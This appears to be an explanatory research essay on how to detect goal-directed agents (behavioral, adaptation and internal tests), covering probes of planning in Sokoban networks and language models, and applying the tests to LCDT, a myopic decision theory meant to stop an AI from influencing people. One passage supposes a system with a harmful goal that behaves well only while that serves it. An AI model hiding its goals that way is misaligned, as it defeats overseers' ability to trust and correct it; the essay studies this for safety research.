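In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

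To look for plans, the researchers trained two probes. For each square, one predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, and the other predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square and chose among five answers (four directions or "never"), so it had 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle. Probes that used the raw board instead did much worse. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined into paths from boxes to targets.

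The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. In some levels, the decoded plan first sent a box along a blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. The plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, as expected if the network used the extra time to search. But a network could also produce these results by gradually refining a guess, without comparing alternatives.

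To test whether the network acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route and a direction vector to encourage the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

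| Layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, and their success varied widely, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. But the probe vectors did much better in almost every case.

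Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a similar network builds its plans. They found channels that hold one number for each square, where a high number means that a box or the player will move in a certain direction from that square. Some of the network's weights extend a path forward from the boxes, and others extend it backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths conflict, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. These findings are better evidence that the network evaluates plans than examples of it changing plans, because they explain how it rejects a bad route.

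Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other independently trained networks. This partly reduces the worry that every network might pursue a goal in its own way, though all five had the same architecture.

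They also found that the numbers in the path channels do not depend on a route's length, even though the network's behavior suggests that it values short routes. Training penalized every step, and the network usually takes the shorter of two routes. It does so because it usually finishes connecting the shorter route first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. They describe the network as an agentic mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

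### Plans in language models

The results for language models are less clear. Arghal and colleagues, whose GPT-OSS-20B agent collected useless keys, also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the agent's activations. A linear probe identified only 39% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network reached about 70–75%. The reconstructed maps were imprecise but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

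On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. The researchers take this as evidence that many of its mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But depending on the size of the grid, 61% to 87% of the moves that looked wrong on the reconstructed map were right on the real one, so many of the apparent errors in the agent's picture may be errors in the probe.

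Another probe was used to predict the agent's coming moves from the model's activations. From activations after the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activations before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, though guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. When Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid with the agent or goal in a different place, one layer at a time, the model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once always changed the move, but that comes close to giving the model the other grid, so it provides little evidence about where a plan might be.

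Hanna and Ameisen found causal evidence of planning in a simpler task. To count as planning, they require the model's representation of a word to cause it to produce that word later, and also to shape the words leading up to it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" instead of "a", a model needs to represent "accountant" already. In Qwen-3 models, they found features (patterns of activation with a recognizable meaning) for "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold in cases where the model had failed made it much more likely.

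Only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose internals were examined, chose "an" reliably. But strengthening the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so a model can have some of the mechanisms for planning even when it performs poorly. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to fit it. Choosing an article to suit the next word is planning in a very limited sense, and most people would want more evidence before calling a model an agent.

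### When the tools find nothing

A failed search for a plan is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Ma and Rui replaced the output of individual attention heads (which move information between positions in the text) in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing any one head had no measurable effect on the rhyme, but replacing five together changed it 46% of the time. If they had stopped after testing single heads, they could have concluded that no head carried the plan. Similarly, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect the Sokoban player in 53.2% of cases by changing the channels for its movement, but in only 20.7% with a probe. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

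Suppose a tool detects planning in 60% of the networks that plan and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A positive result multiplies the odds of planning by 0.60/0.05 = 12, while a negative result multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Starting from even odds, the probability of planning rises to 92% after a positive result but falls only to 30% after a negative one. For LCDT, a 30% chance that a network plans is too high to safely label it a non-agent. Positive results are valuable because they can distinguish a planner from a system that only copies a planner's outputs. But they apply only to the task studied, and the same network may not plan in another.

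### A necessary condition for agency

Instead of looking for a particular goal or plan, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, ask whether a system changes its own way of responding. They sort systems into three classes, where I is the input, R the output and ε random noise:

- **Class I:** R(t) = α(t)·I(t) + ε(t). The system scales its input and keeps no memory. The factor α may change over time, but not because of the input.
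- **Class II:** R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The system can remember past inputs, but the rule T stays fixed.
- **Class III:** R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R(t)). The system's own output changes the rule it will apply next.

Their examples are a simple thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it received earlier) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but not all of them are. The adaptive memristor is in Class III even though, as they point out, it does not learn.

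A condition like this can only rule systems out. If it is correct, a tester can label a plain resistor a non-agent without looking for goals, but she learns very little when a system passes. If the classes are clear, ruling systems out would still be useful for LCDT, which needs to avoid treating every object as a decision-maker.

The boundaries between the classes are not entirely clear. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because its internal state changes while the equations governing it stay the same. The same is true of a trained recurrent network with frozen weights, yet they list recurrent networks in Class III. If the Sokoban network belongs with the memristor, the condition rules it out as an agent, despite the strong evidence that it plans. One could also move the adaptive memristor to Class II by counting its sensitivity as part of its internal state, since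 a fixed equation governs that too. The tester has to decide what counts as state and what as rule, much as she has to separate ordinary variables from mechanisms in an adaptation test.

Even with that settled, it is hard to show that a system fails the condition. Kagan and colleagues test for adaptation by measuring whether the relation between input and output drifts over time. When they fed the adaptive memristor a signal that oscillated faster and faster, its sensitivity rose clearly only once the signal was fast enough to trigger the adaptation. A tester who tried only slow signals could have wrongly concluded that the memristor fails the condition.

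## Where the tests disagree

The table below applies the three kinds of test to seven systems. Some verdicts come from Kenton and colleagues or Orseau and colleagues, and the rest follow from applying the tests as defined.

| System | Behavioral test | Adaptation test | Internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to fit a pipe | Undecided or agent, depending on the sizes considered | Not an agent | Not an agent |
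| Thermostat | Borderline | Not an agent alone; an agent with its designers | Stored target, no planning |
| Wall-follower | Device | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Frozen game-playing policy | Agent | Not an agent | Depends on the network |
| Reinforcement learner with its training | Device early in training, agent later | Agent | Reward signal and update rule |
| Human | Agent in most situations | Agent | Agent, though goals are hard to locate in the brain |
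| Language model with fixed weights | Agent for some goals | Depends on what "policy" means | Planning in some tasks |

### The rock, the thermostat and the wall-follower

Kenton and colleagues object that a compression test may count the rock in the pipe as an agent, and the formulas in Orseau and colleagues support this. Suppose the tester allows three sizes (too small, exactly right and too large), looks at the rock T times and records "exactly right" each time. If the goal is to stop the water, the agent description gives this record a probability of 1/(T + 1), while the device description gives it 2/((T + 1)(T + 2)). The odds for an agent are therefore (T + 2)/2 to 1, or 50 to 1 after 98 looks.

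Most of that comes from treating each observation of the rock as a new choice. If the tester counts the rock's size as a single output, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and if she allows just two possible sizes, they are even. The calculation can't separate luck from purpose, but widening the pipe can, because the rock stays the same size. If a plumber picked the rock from a pile, she would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass the adaptation test.

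A lump of soft clay is a harder case because it spreads to fill a wider pipe. The cutting conditions deal with this. Once the water is shut off for good, the clay's shape no longer affects the flow. The clay still spreads to fit whatever pipe it is in, so it is not adapting for the sake of the flow.

The thermostat is a borderline case for the behavioral test, but it fails the adaptation test unless the tester counts its designers as part of the system. If its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would turn the cooler on in a cold room and leave it on indefinitely. An internal test gives a mixed result, because the dial setting represents an outcome and guides the output, but nothing in the device predicts the effects of its actions.

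All the tests agree on the wall-follower. Its fixed list of reactions would stay the same if hitting walls became harmless or even useful. The behavioral test would probably give the same result in a fairer comparison than the one with the four balloons. In open space, several moves avoid the walls equally well, so the next move is easier to predict from the rule, which specifies a single move, than from the goal of avoiding walls.

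### The mouse's choice in full

The mouse goes left or right and sees nothing before it moves. Suppose it goes right a times and left b times. The device formula in Orseau and colleagues has one factor for each context that the device can tell apart. With one context and two actions, it reduces to

P(record | device) = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

For the agent description, let cheese be the only goal. While the cheese is mostly on the right, going right is the best action, so the mouse has taken the best action a times and the other one b times. There is only one wrong action, so the formula has no need to divide the errors among several. This gives

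P(record | agent) = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

The two probabilities are identical, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 1/2 for every a and b. If it goes right nine times out of ten, both descriptions give the record a probability of 1/110. If it goes right a hundred times in a row, both give 1/101. Watching for longer never helps, because with only two options, "goes right with some unknown probability" and "wants what is on the right and errs with some unknown probability" are the same hypothesis.

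A tester might try to break the tie by assuming that an agent takes the best action more than half the time. If cheese is the only goal she lists, this raises the odds in favor of an agent to at most 2 to 1. If she also lists the opposite goal, avoiding the cheese, the odds return to exactly even.

Now the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in most episodes and waits for the mouse's habits to settle. Suppose the mouse went right in 40 of 50 episodes before the change and in 10 of 50 after it. The mouse passes the adaptation test, while a clockwork toy that goes right in all 100 episodes fails.

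The new data also break the tie in the Bayesian calculation. The mouse has taken the better action 80 times out of 100. Under a device description that doesn't include the cheese's move, it has gone right 50 times and left 50 times. The probabilities are 80!20!/101! under the agent description and 50!50!/101! under the device description, so the odds for an agent are about 190 million to 1. For the toy, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1 in favor of a device. But the mouse's odds depend on giving the device description less information than the agent description. If the tester gives the device description one context for each position of the cheese, it can fit the two habits separately, and the odds for an agent fall to about 5 to 1.

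### A frozen policy on its way to a balloon

The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon is the reverse case. Its path gave odds of 940 to 1 that the triangle was an agent. Orseau and colleagues chose the path by hand, but a frozen network that had learned to reach the balloon could produce the same path and would get the same odds.

Suppose someone then rewires the controls so that "up" moves the triangle down and "left" moves it right. The network keeps giving the commands that used to work, so the triangle moves away from the balloon or bumps into walls, however long the experiment lasts. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the network is not an agent.

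Moving the balloon would be a less reliable test than changing the controls. A network that memorized one route would go to the balloon's old square, but a network that sees the whole grid may have learned to head for the balloon wherever it is. That network would reach the balloon's new position without changing its policy. Neither network can learn from the results of its actions, so both fail when the controls change.

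Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. If engineers trained the network again with the new controls, it would learn to reach the balloon again, so the network together with its training passes their test. Under the behavioral test, however, this larger system would probably count as a device, because its moves are close to random early in training.

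The two verdicts on the frozen network support different predictions. Odds of 940 to 1 are a good reason to expect the triangle to reach the balloon again tomorrow if nothing changes, but the failed adaptation test is a good reason not to expect this once someone has rewired the controls. Similarly, if officials changed the rules of Go so that the smaller territory won, AlphaGo's frozen network would keep gaining territory and therefore lose games.

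Internal tests can produce yet another result. The Sokoban networks described earlier have frozen weights and would presumably fail if someone reversed their controls, but they contain machinery that extends promising routes and suppresses bad ones. A small network that only memorized a route to the balloon would lack this machinery.

### Does a language model change its policy or follow it?

People pass the adaptation test easily, partly because an experimenter can tell them what has changed, as Kenton and colleagues point out. But people do not always adapt. Kenton and colleagues say that people may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and open to manipulation, like tools, in others. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) mentions the Einstellung effect, a 1942 finding that people keep using a solution they have learned when a better one is available.

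An experimenter can also tell a language model what has changed. Whether the model's response counts as adaptation depends on how we define its policy. Let h be everything the model has read so far in a conversation, o what it observes now, and f the function its weights compute, so that its action is f(h, o). If we define the policy as f, it is as fixed as that of the network that steers the triangle. If we define it as f(h, ·), the rule the model follows after reading h, it can change with every message.

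The method in Kenton and colleagues seems to support the second definition. Under that method, whatever a system learned in earlier rounds counts as a change of policy. If a round is one task in a conversation, h is the record of those earlier rounds. A mouse's brain also follows the same physical laws while only its state changes, so if a fixed underlying function disqualified a system, mice and people would fail too.

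The second definition could count too many systems as agents, since a thermostat's output also depends on its input. But a thermostat registers only the temperature, so it cannot detect that the heater now cools. A model that has access to the results of its earlier actions can detect that an action no longer has the same effect. A fair test should therefore change something that the system can discover only from those results or from an announcement.

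The change of policy may also be temporary. In a new conversation with no record of the old one, the model returns to its original policy. An experimenter may therefore find an agent when treating each task as a round, but will find a frozen policy when treating each conversation as a round.

### How models respond to changed consequences

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task much like the mouse's. The player sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right", and earns $5 or $25 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Then, without warning, the correct answer for every word flips. After one mistake, a player who infers that the whole rule has reversed can switch all four answers, whereas one who learns word by word has to get each word wrong before relearning it.

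In sessions that showed this inference, accuracy fell almost to zero on the first trial after the switch. On the second trial, people recovered to over 90% and language models to about 80%. Selection partly explains those figures, because Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions by whether accuracy on this second trial was above chance. The share of sessions showing the inference is more informative. It was smaller for models than for people, and higher for larger open-weight models than for smaller ones. The internal evidence is consistent with the behavior. In the sessions with inference, the models' activations represented the current rule separately from the word, and training that pushed the higher layers toward this structure made the inference 2.7 times as common.

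*When Successful Strategies Fail* tests agents on longer computer tasks. It starts with a task the agent can already solve and alters the environment so that the known solution stops working, for example by making a directory read-only. It discards any alteration under which the original solution still works, so success nearly always requires a new strategy. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 97.0% of the time in the original environments and 74.5% in the altered ones, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 78.6% to 29.4%. Announcing the alteration in the instructions recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. Noticing the change was not the main difficulty, since GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

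*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) hid the rule that links actions to payoffs and changed it partway through without warning. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice 100%, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Sol 61.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 8.1%. To assess adaptation, these scores can be compared with those from a version in which the rule never changed. GPT-6 Sol scored hardly any higher in that version, so the change had little effect on its score, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14.7 points higher. The weakest models scored less than a point higher, but only because they had never learned the first rule, so a small difference between the two versions does not necessarily mean that a system adapted.

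Ye also found that an agent can complete most tasks with little adaptation. Agents had several groups of interchangeable tools, and the reliable group changed without notice during the session. GPT-5.5 still completed most tasks, but largely by calling unreliable groups along with the reliable one, which works whichever group is reliable. Ye measured adaptation by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, and GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14. An instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure raised its score to 0.86, but raised the score of a weaker model, mimo-v2.5, only from 0.13 to 0.15. Since a short instruction can determine whether the same weights do well or badly, a tester has to say whether the prompt is part of the system.

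The kind of training also seems to matter. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), two models used a distance calculator that reported a change in one of its required settings. The model trained by reinforcement adopted the new setting, while the one trained to imitate examples ignored the message. Training a model to imitate people does not guarantee that it adapts as they do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model of human choices, on two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time and swapped odds after 50 trials. Although its training data included a similar task, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the machine that was now worse after the swap, and in some runs not at all.

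Together, these experiments make it hard to call current language models frozen in the way the triangle's network is. Within a conversation, the models discover that their actions have different consequences than before, and they act differently as a result. They do this less reliably than their performance on familiar tasks would suggest, so a tester who tries only one change could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

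### Behavior or structure?

Researchers also disagree about what the tests should detect. Rajcic and Søgaard connect this disagreement to two traditions in philosophy. Behavioral tests follow Dennett, for whom a reason is the best explanation someone can give for an action. Internal tests fit better with the belief-desire-intention account, which Rajcic and Søgaard trace to the philosopher Donald Davidson. On that account, a reason is a state of the agent that causes the action.

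The best argument for defining goal-directedness by behavior is that people who worry about AI safety want the label to help them predict what a system will do. If two systems would do the same thing in every possible situation, every prediction about one holds for the other, and giving them different labels would serve no purpose. Similarly, a letter carrier who only wants to know whether a dog will bite doesn't need to distinguish real anger from a pretense that leads to exactly the same bites. Someone who takes this view can accept that looking inside a system is often the only practical way to predict its behavior, but would treat what they find there as evidence of goal-directedness rather than as part of its definition.

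The best argument for testing structure is that nobody ever observes a system's behavior in every situation. The full AlphaGo program searches ahead, unlike its network alone, but a record of ordinary games might not show which of them was playing. Knowing that only one of them searches still helps to predict how each will handle an unfamiliar position. A definition based on total behavior requires a comparison that no one can carry out. It also relies on the unrealistic possibility that two generally capable systems could always behave identically but work very differently. For that to happen, one of them would almost certainly need an enormous table of responses. Even for the mouse's game, a table that covered every possible history of 100 episodes would need 4¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰.

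Arghal and colleagues add that a system with a harmful goal might behave well as long as that is useful to it. This is a strong reason to examine a system's internals, but it does not refute the behavioral definition, because such a system would behave badly in some other situation. The argument for structure is more convincing as advice on how to test, while the argument for behavior better explains why the result matters.

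Some of the evidence against relying on behavior applies only to passive observation. Rajcic and Søgaard cite the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, who argue that only strict laboratory conditions can show whether an animal acts on intentions. On that view, approaching food does not by itself show that an animal intends to get the food. Experimenters could test for that intention without examining the animal's brain by changing what its approach leads to.

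### If testers could observe every intervention

Much of the disagreement in the table would disappear if a tester could give a system as much time to learn as it needs and see what it does after every possible change to its surroundings. The rock would block one pipe and let water through all the wider ones, and the frozen network would miss the balloon under most arrangements of the controls, so their supposed goals would predict very little.

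With two positions of the cheese, the odds were 5 to 1 in favor of an agent over a device that registers the change. If the experimenter also reversed the effect of the ice, there would be four arrangements, and a mouse that took the better action in 40 of 50 episodes under each would raise the odds to about 180 to 1. The odds would rise because a goal can account for all four habits with a single error rate, while the device hypothesis requires a separate number for each.

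The tester might still not know which goal a system has. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments on behavior can in principle identify an agent's goal if the tester can design the environments and the agent sees everything in them, maximizes its utility and generalizes perfectly. They doubt that these assumptions hold for language models. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the tester cannot assume that the system plans well, more than one goal fits everything she observes.

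Testers would also still disagree about where to draw a system's boundary. The thermostat alone would get a different label from the thermostat with its designers, because they are different systems. Two testers could agree on every action a language model would ever take and yet disagree about whether its policy is f or f(h, ·).

Even with the boundary fixed, the tests can conflict over a system that adapts by a trivial rule. Suppose a toy mouse repeats its last move if it found cheese and switches sides if it did not. When the cheese is mostly on the right, going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the toy settles into going right in 70% of episodes. After the experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left, the toy goes right in 30%. It also meets the cutting conditions, because if the experimenter puts the toy on a random side in every episode, it finds cheese half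 the time wherever the cheese tends to be, and its habits stop responding to the cheese's position.

Under the adaptation test, the toy's choice therefore counts as a decision. But a device description that includes the result of the last episode predicts every move exactly. In a typical record of 100 episodes, with the cheese on each side half the time, it beats the description of the toy as a cheese-seeker by more than 10²¹ to 1. The toy contains a memory of its last move and no plan. The instruction that raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 was almost the same as the toy's rule.

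## Which test a myopic rule can run inside a learned world model

The designers of an LCDT system could run the tests in its world model, since they can't experiment on every person the system will meet. They would change what a simulated person's actions lead to, then check what the model predicts she would do, without having to rearrange anyone's real surroundings for months.

A test run inside a learned world model only turns the model's existing predictions into labels, so the labels can't be more accurate than the predictions. If the model predicts that people never adapt to anything, for example, an adaptation test inside it will label nobody an agent.

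### What each test needs from the model

| Test | What the world model must supply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | The candidate's inputs and outputs, a list of goals, and a planner for each goal | Planning |
| Adaptation | How the candidate's policy would change once it learned of new consequences | The number of possible changes |
| Internal | A working model of the candidate's insides | Getting such a model at all |

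The behavioral test can use real or simulated records. Simulated records can cover situations that the candidate has never met, though they show only what the model predicts. The model also has to represent what the candidate perceives, because a move that looks foolish to an observer may be the best one given what the candidate saw. Each candidate has its own actions and surroundings, so a tester can't test a shopkeeper's customers against the plans used for the shopkeeper.

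The adaptation test needs mechanism variables and the arrows between them, but a system can make good decisions without these. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the models that different decision theories require. Causal decision theory needs a model that predicts the effects of interventions, but its calculation doesn't use mechanism variables. In principle, one could build such a model by randomly assigning actions to many similar decision-makers and recording what they observed and what utility they received.

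Data of this kind might show how a shopkeeper responds to an offer, but not how her habits would change if sales stopped earning her money. LCDT calculates the way CDT does, but on an altered graph. So it seems a world model could support every calculation LCDT makes and still lack what the adaptation test needs to produce the labels.

An internal test needs a model of the candidate's brain or program. A world model might contain a copy of a program's code or weights, but nobody has a comparable model of a person's brain, and a world model can predict people well without representing neurons. So a system that relied only on internal tests could not label people as agents, and people are the agents that LCDT's designers worry about most.

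### What the tests cost

Apart from the planning, the Bayesian test in Orseau and colleagues takes little compute. Its computing time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of steps in the record, so four goals and 100 steps take about 400 evaluations. The version that lets the candidate switch goals also tries 50 error rates, which raises the total to 20,000. With 1,000 goals and 10,000 steps, that version would take 500 million evaluations, which is still little for a modern computer.

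The planning takes much more computation, because the tester has to solve one planning problem per goal before she can score anything. In the gridworld, a state was the triangle's position. In a richer model, 30 yes-or-no variables make about a billion states. The number of goals can grow even faster. If any set of states can be a goal, n such variables allow 2^(2ⁿ) goals.

One shortcut is to consider only goals about a single variable, such as "the door is locked". A model with 100 yes-or-no variables then gives 200 goals to consider. The shortcut misses anyone whose goal combines several variables, such as a guard who wants the door locked only while the building is empty.

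Another shortcut is to plan approximately, but a weak planner makes the test least reliable for the most capable candidates. If a chess master sacrifices her queen to win ten moves later, a planner that looks three moves ahead will score the sacrifice as a mistake, and enough of these scoring errors will make her look like a device rather than an agent.

In the adaptation test, the number of possible mechanisms for a variable grows rapidly with its number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes has 2ᵏ combinations of inputs. A deterministic mechanism assigns one of two outputs to each combination, so there are 2^(2ᵏ) possible mechanisms. That gives 4 for one cause, 16 for two, 256 for three, 65,536 for four and about 4.3 billion for five. Two variables with five causes each have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of mechanisms.

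Kenton and colleagues assume that the experimenter can set any of these mechanisms. For each pair of variables, their basic procedure may have to try every setting of all the others. They mention that more efficient algorithms exist, but these usually rely on stronger assumptions.

Their proof suggests a much shorter test. It uses one path from the decision to an outcome the agent cares about, on which each variable copies the one before it, and then reverses the last step. For the mouse, a tester could ask the model for the policy in two worlds without ice, one with the cheese always on the right and one with it always on the left. She could then ask for the policy in two more worlds where the mouse's choice doesn't affect its final position, again with the cheese on the right in one and on the left in the other. If the policy differs between the first two worlds but not between the last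 two, the choice is a decision.

This takes four predictions for each pair of a candidate and an outcome. A model with 100 variables has 9,900 ordered pairs, so the test takes 39,600 predictions. LCDT needs fewer, because a label affects the system's choice only if the labeled variable lies on a path from the system's action to its utility. If 10 variables lie on such paths, the tester needs 10 × 99 × 4 = 3,960 predictions. She should still check those 10 against outcomes elsewhere in the model, since people often care about things that don't affect the AI system's utility.

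The short test can miss some of what people want. Someone may want a key only if there is a door to open, and a test that changes who gets the key but leaves out the door will find no response. The four worlds are also very artificial. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* worries that LCDT's altered graph could give a learned model inputs far outside its training data and produce garbage. The same could happen here, since few people have lived in a world where one choice settles everything that follows. Responses to milder changes would be easier to predict, but they would also be smaller.

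### Does a learned model contain the right causal knowledge?

All this assumes the model has learned what causes what. Kenton and colleagues assume access to experimental data, and leave for future work the question of when observation alone would be enough to find agents. A world model learns mostly from observation, and partly from the effects of its own actions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent able to choose well after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In their setup, the agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

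A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose a mouse chooses a side on a floor without ice, and the cheese is on the right with probability q, which the mouse knows and the observer doesn't. The observer announces that, with probability λ, someone will put the cheese on the left, wherever it was before. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − λ)q, so a mouse that chooses optimally switches to the left when this falls below one half. If it switches at λ = 4/9, the observer can infer from the mouse's choices alone that q = 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9.

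The general proof does this for every variable that influences the agent's utility, including those the agent never observes. It works for almost all decision problems of the kind considered, except finely tuned cases. If the agent's utility is slightly below the maximum, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak influences.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To assess their risks without trial and error, she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

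The theorem only partly covers LCDT's situation, because it applies to tasks in which the decision doesn't influence the environment, such as classifying images, while LCDT is meant for cases where the system's action influences other people. Richens and Everitt make this assumption mainly to simplify the proof, and they expect they could extend it. They also point out that rewarding an agent for robustness doesn't ensure it can learn the causal model. If its data fit two causal directions equally well, it can't learn which is right, so it can't become robust.

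The theorem recovers an ordinary causal graph, in which a change to one variable leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The adaptation test, however, measures which other mechanisms respond. One could add the mechanisms as extra variables and apply the theorem to the larger graph, but only if that graph has no loops, and two people who adapt to each other form a loop.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider new goals instead of new surroundings. They study agents that can reach goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and that succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

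|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the icy floor, where P is 0.75, the error for an agent with δ = 0.1 is at most 0.20 when n is 11, 0.06 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. The method relies on either-or goals. For instance, the observer could ask a robot to aim either for at most r slips in 100 moves or for more than r slips, and see which it chooses as r rises. The value of r at which its choice changes shows how often it expects to slip.

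In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a version of the method recovered models with low average errors from simulated agents. It did so even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

They also prove that none of this holds for agents they call myopic, which have to be good only at goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even though its policy reveals nothing about these probabilities. An LCDT system isn't myopic in this sense, because it may plan far ahead. But the guarantee depends on competence, and an LCDT system is deliberately incompetent at goals it could reach only by influencing people, so its success at other goals doesn't show that it has learned how people respond. It would have to learn this by predicting people, which Shimi and Hubinger allow, since the cuts apply only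 when the system chooses.

The learned model may also lack the arrows themselves. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can handle every new goal without knowing the causal direction between two variables that change in the same time step. Suppose a model moves forward one day at a time and records a shop's price and its sales. Almost any pattern in these data fits both a model in which the price affects sales and one in which sales affect the price. Applying LCDT requires knowing which is right, because LCDT cuts arrows that enter decisions. Shorter time steps would help, since fewer causes and effects would fall in the same step.

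Records of behavior can also fit more than one causal model. In one proof, Bellot and colleagues construct a model that matches every interaction in an observer's record and departs from the expected pattern only when someone sets a certain variable to a value it wouldn't otherwise have had. The outcome is then as low as possible for one setting and as high as possible for the other. The observer can't rule this model out, because her record contains no such cases. An adaptation test inside a world model covers exactly these cases, so without experiments its result depends partly on the model's assumptions.

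In practice, the data are probably better than this worst case. People write about how they responded when a road closed, prices rose or their employer changed its bonus scheme. Such accounts are close to records of adaptation tests, but a model trained on many of them may still not have learned enough. Centaur, the model of human choices described earlier, adapted only weakly when the odds changed, although it had trained on a similar task. If it served as the world model, people's choices could seem to barely depend on the payoffs.

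For people, the adaptation test still seems the most practical of the three. It doesn't require a list of complete plans or a model of the brain, and its short version requires only a few predictions. The designers could also check a sample of those predictions against real people, for example by telling volunteers that the rules of a game have changed.

### Letting the model or its users supply the labels

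Shimi and Hubinger hope to avoid most of this work. They suggest that the world model may form the concept of an agent on its own, in which case the designers would only need to find that concept and read the labels from it.

This is an internal test of the system that does the labeling, not of the candidates, so it can be used even when the candidates are people, whose brains nobody can examine in this way. Like other probes, it may find information about who is an agent that the model doesn't use when it predicts what will happen. The concept of an agent is also loose in everyday texts. Writers say that a virus wants to spread and that the market has made up its mind, but they also describe a crowd as flowing through a gate like water. LCDT would cut too much in the first two cases and too little in the third.

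One commenter on the post suspected that LCDT would stop working once a system became intelligent enough, because some sense of agents is so natural to learn. The reply was that this helps LCDT, which depends on labeling agents accurately. The commenter countered that a system might conclude that it could never influence an agent, but that certain inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" have useful results. Such a system has the concept of an agent, but it also has a second description of the same person in which no part is labeled as an agent. The reply was that the model should know when it is splitting an agent into parts, and still believe that it can't influence the whole. That would solve the problem, but learning the concept doesn't guarantee that the model links the two descriptions in this way.

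Shimi and Hubinger also suggest training the system to imitate how people use the intentional stance. The designers would collect human judgments about many things and train a classifier on them. Running this test would take far less computation than any of the other methods, because the system would apply the classifier once to each variable, with no planning or simulated experiments.

The system would get only people's judgments, not their reasons, so the method would be least reliable for things that people rarely see. People can say whether a dog or a lamp is an agent, but they can't judge a single number in a learned model's description of a room. The designers would first have to translate the model's variables into something people recognize.

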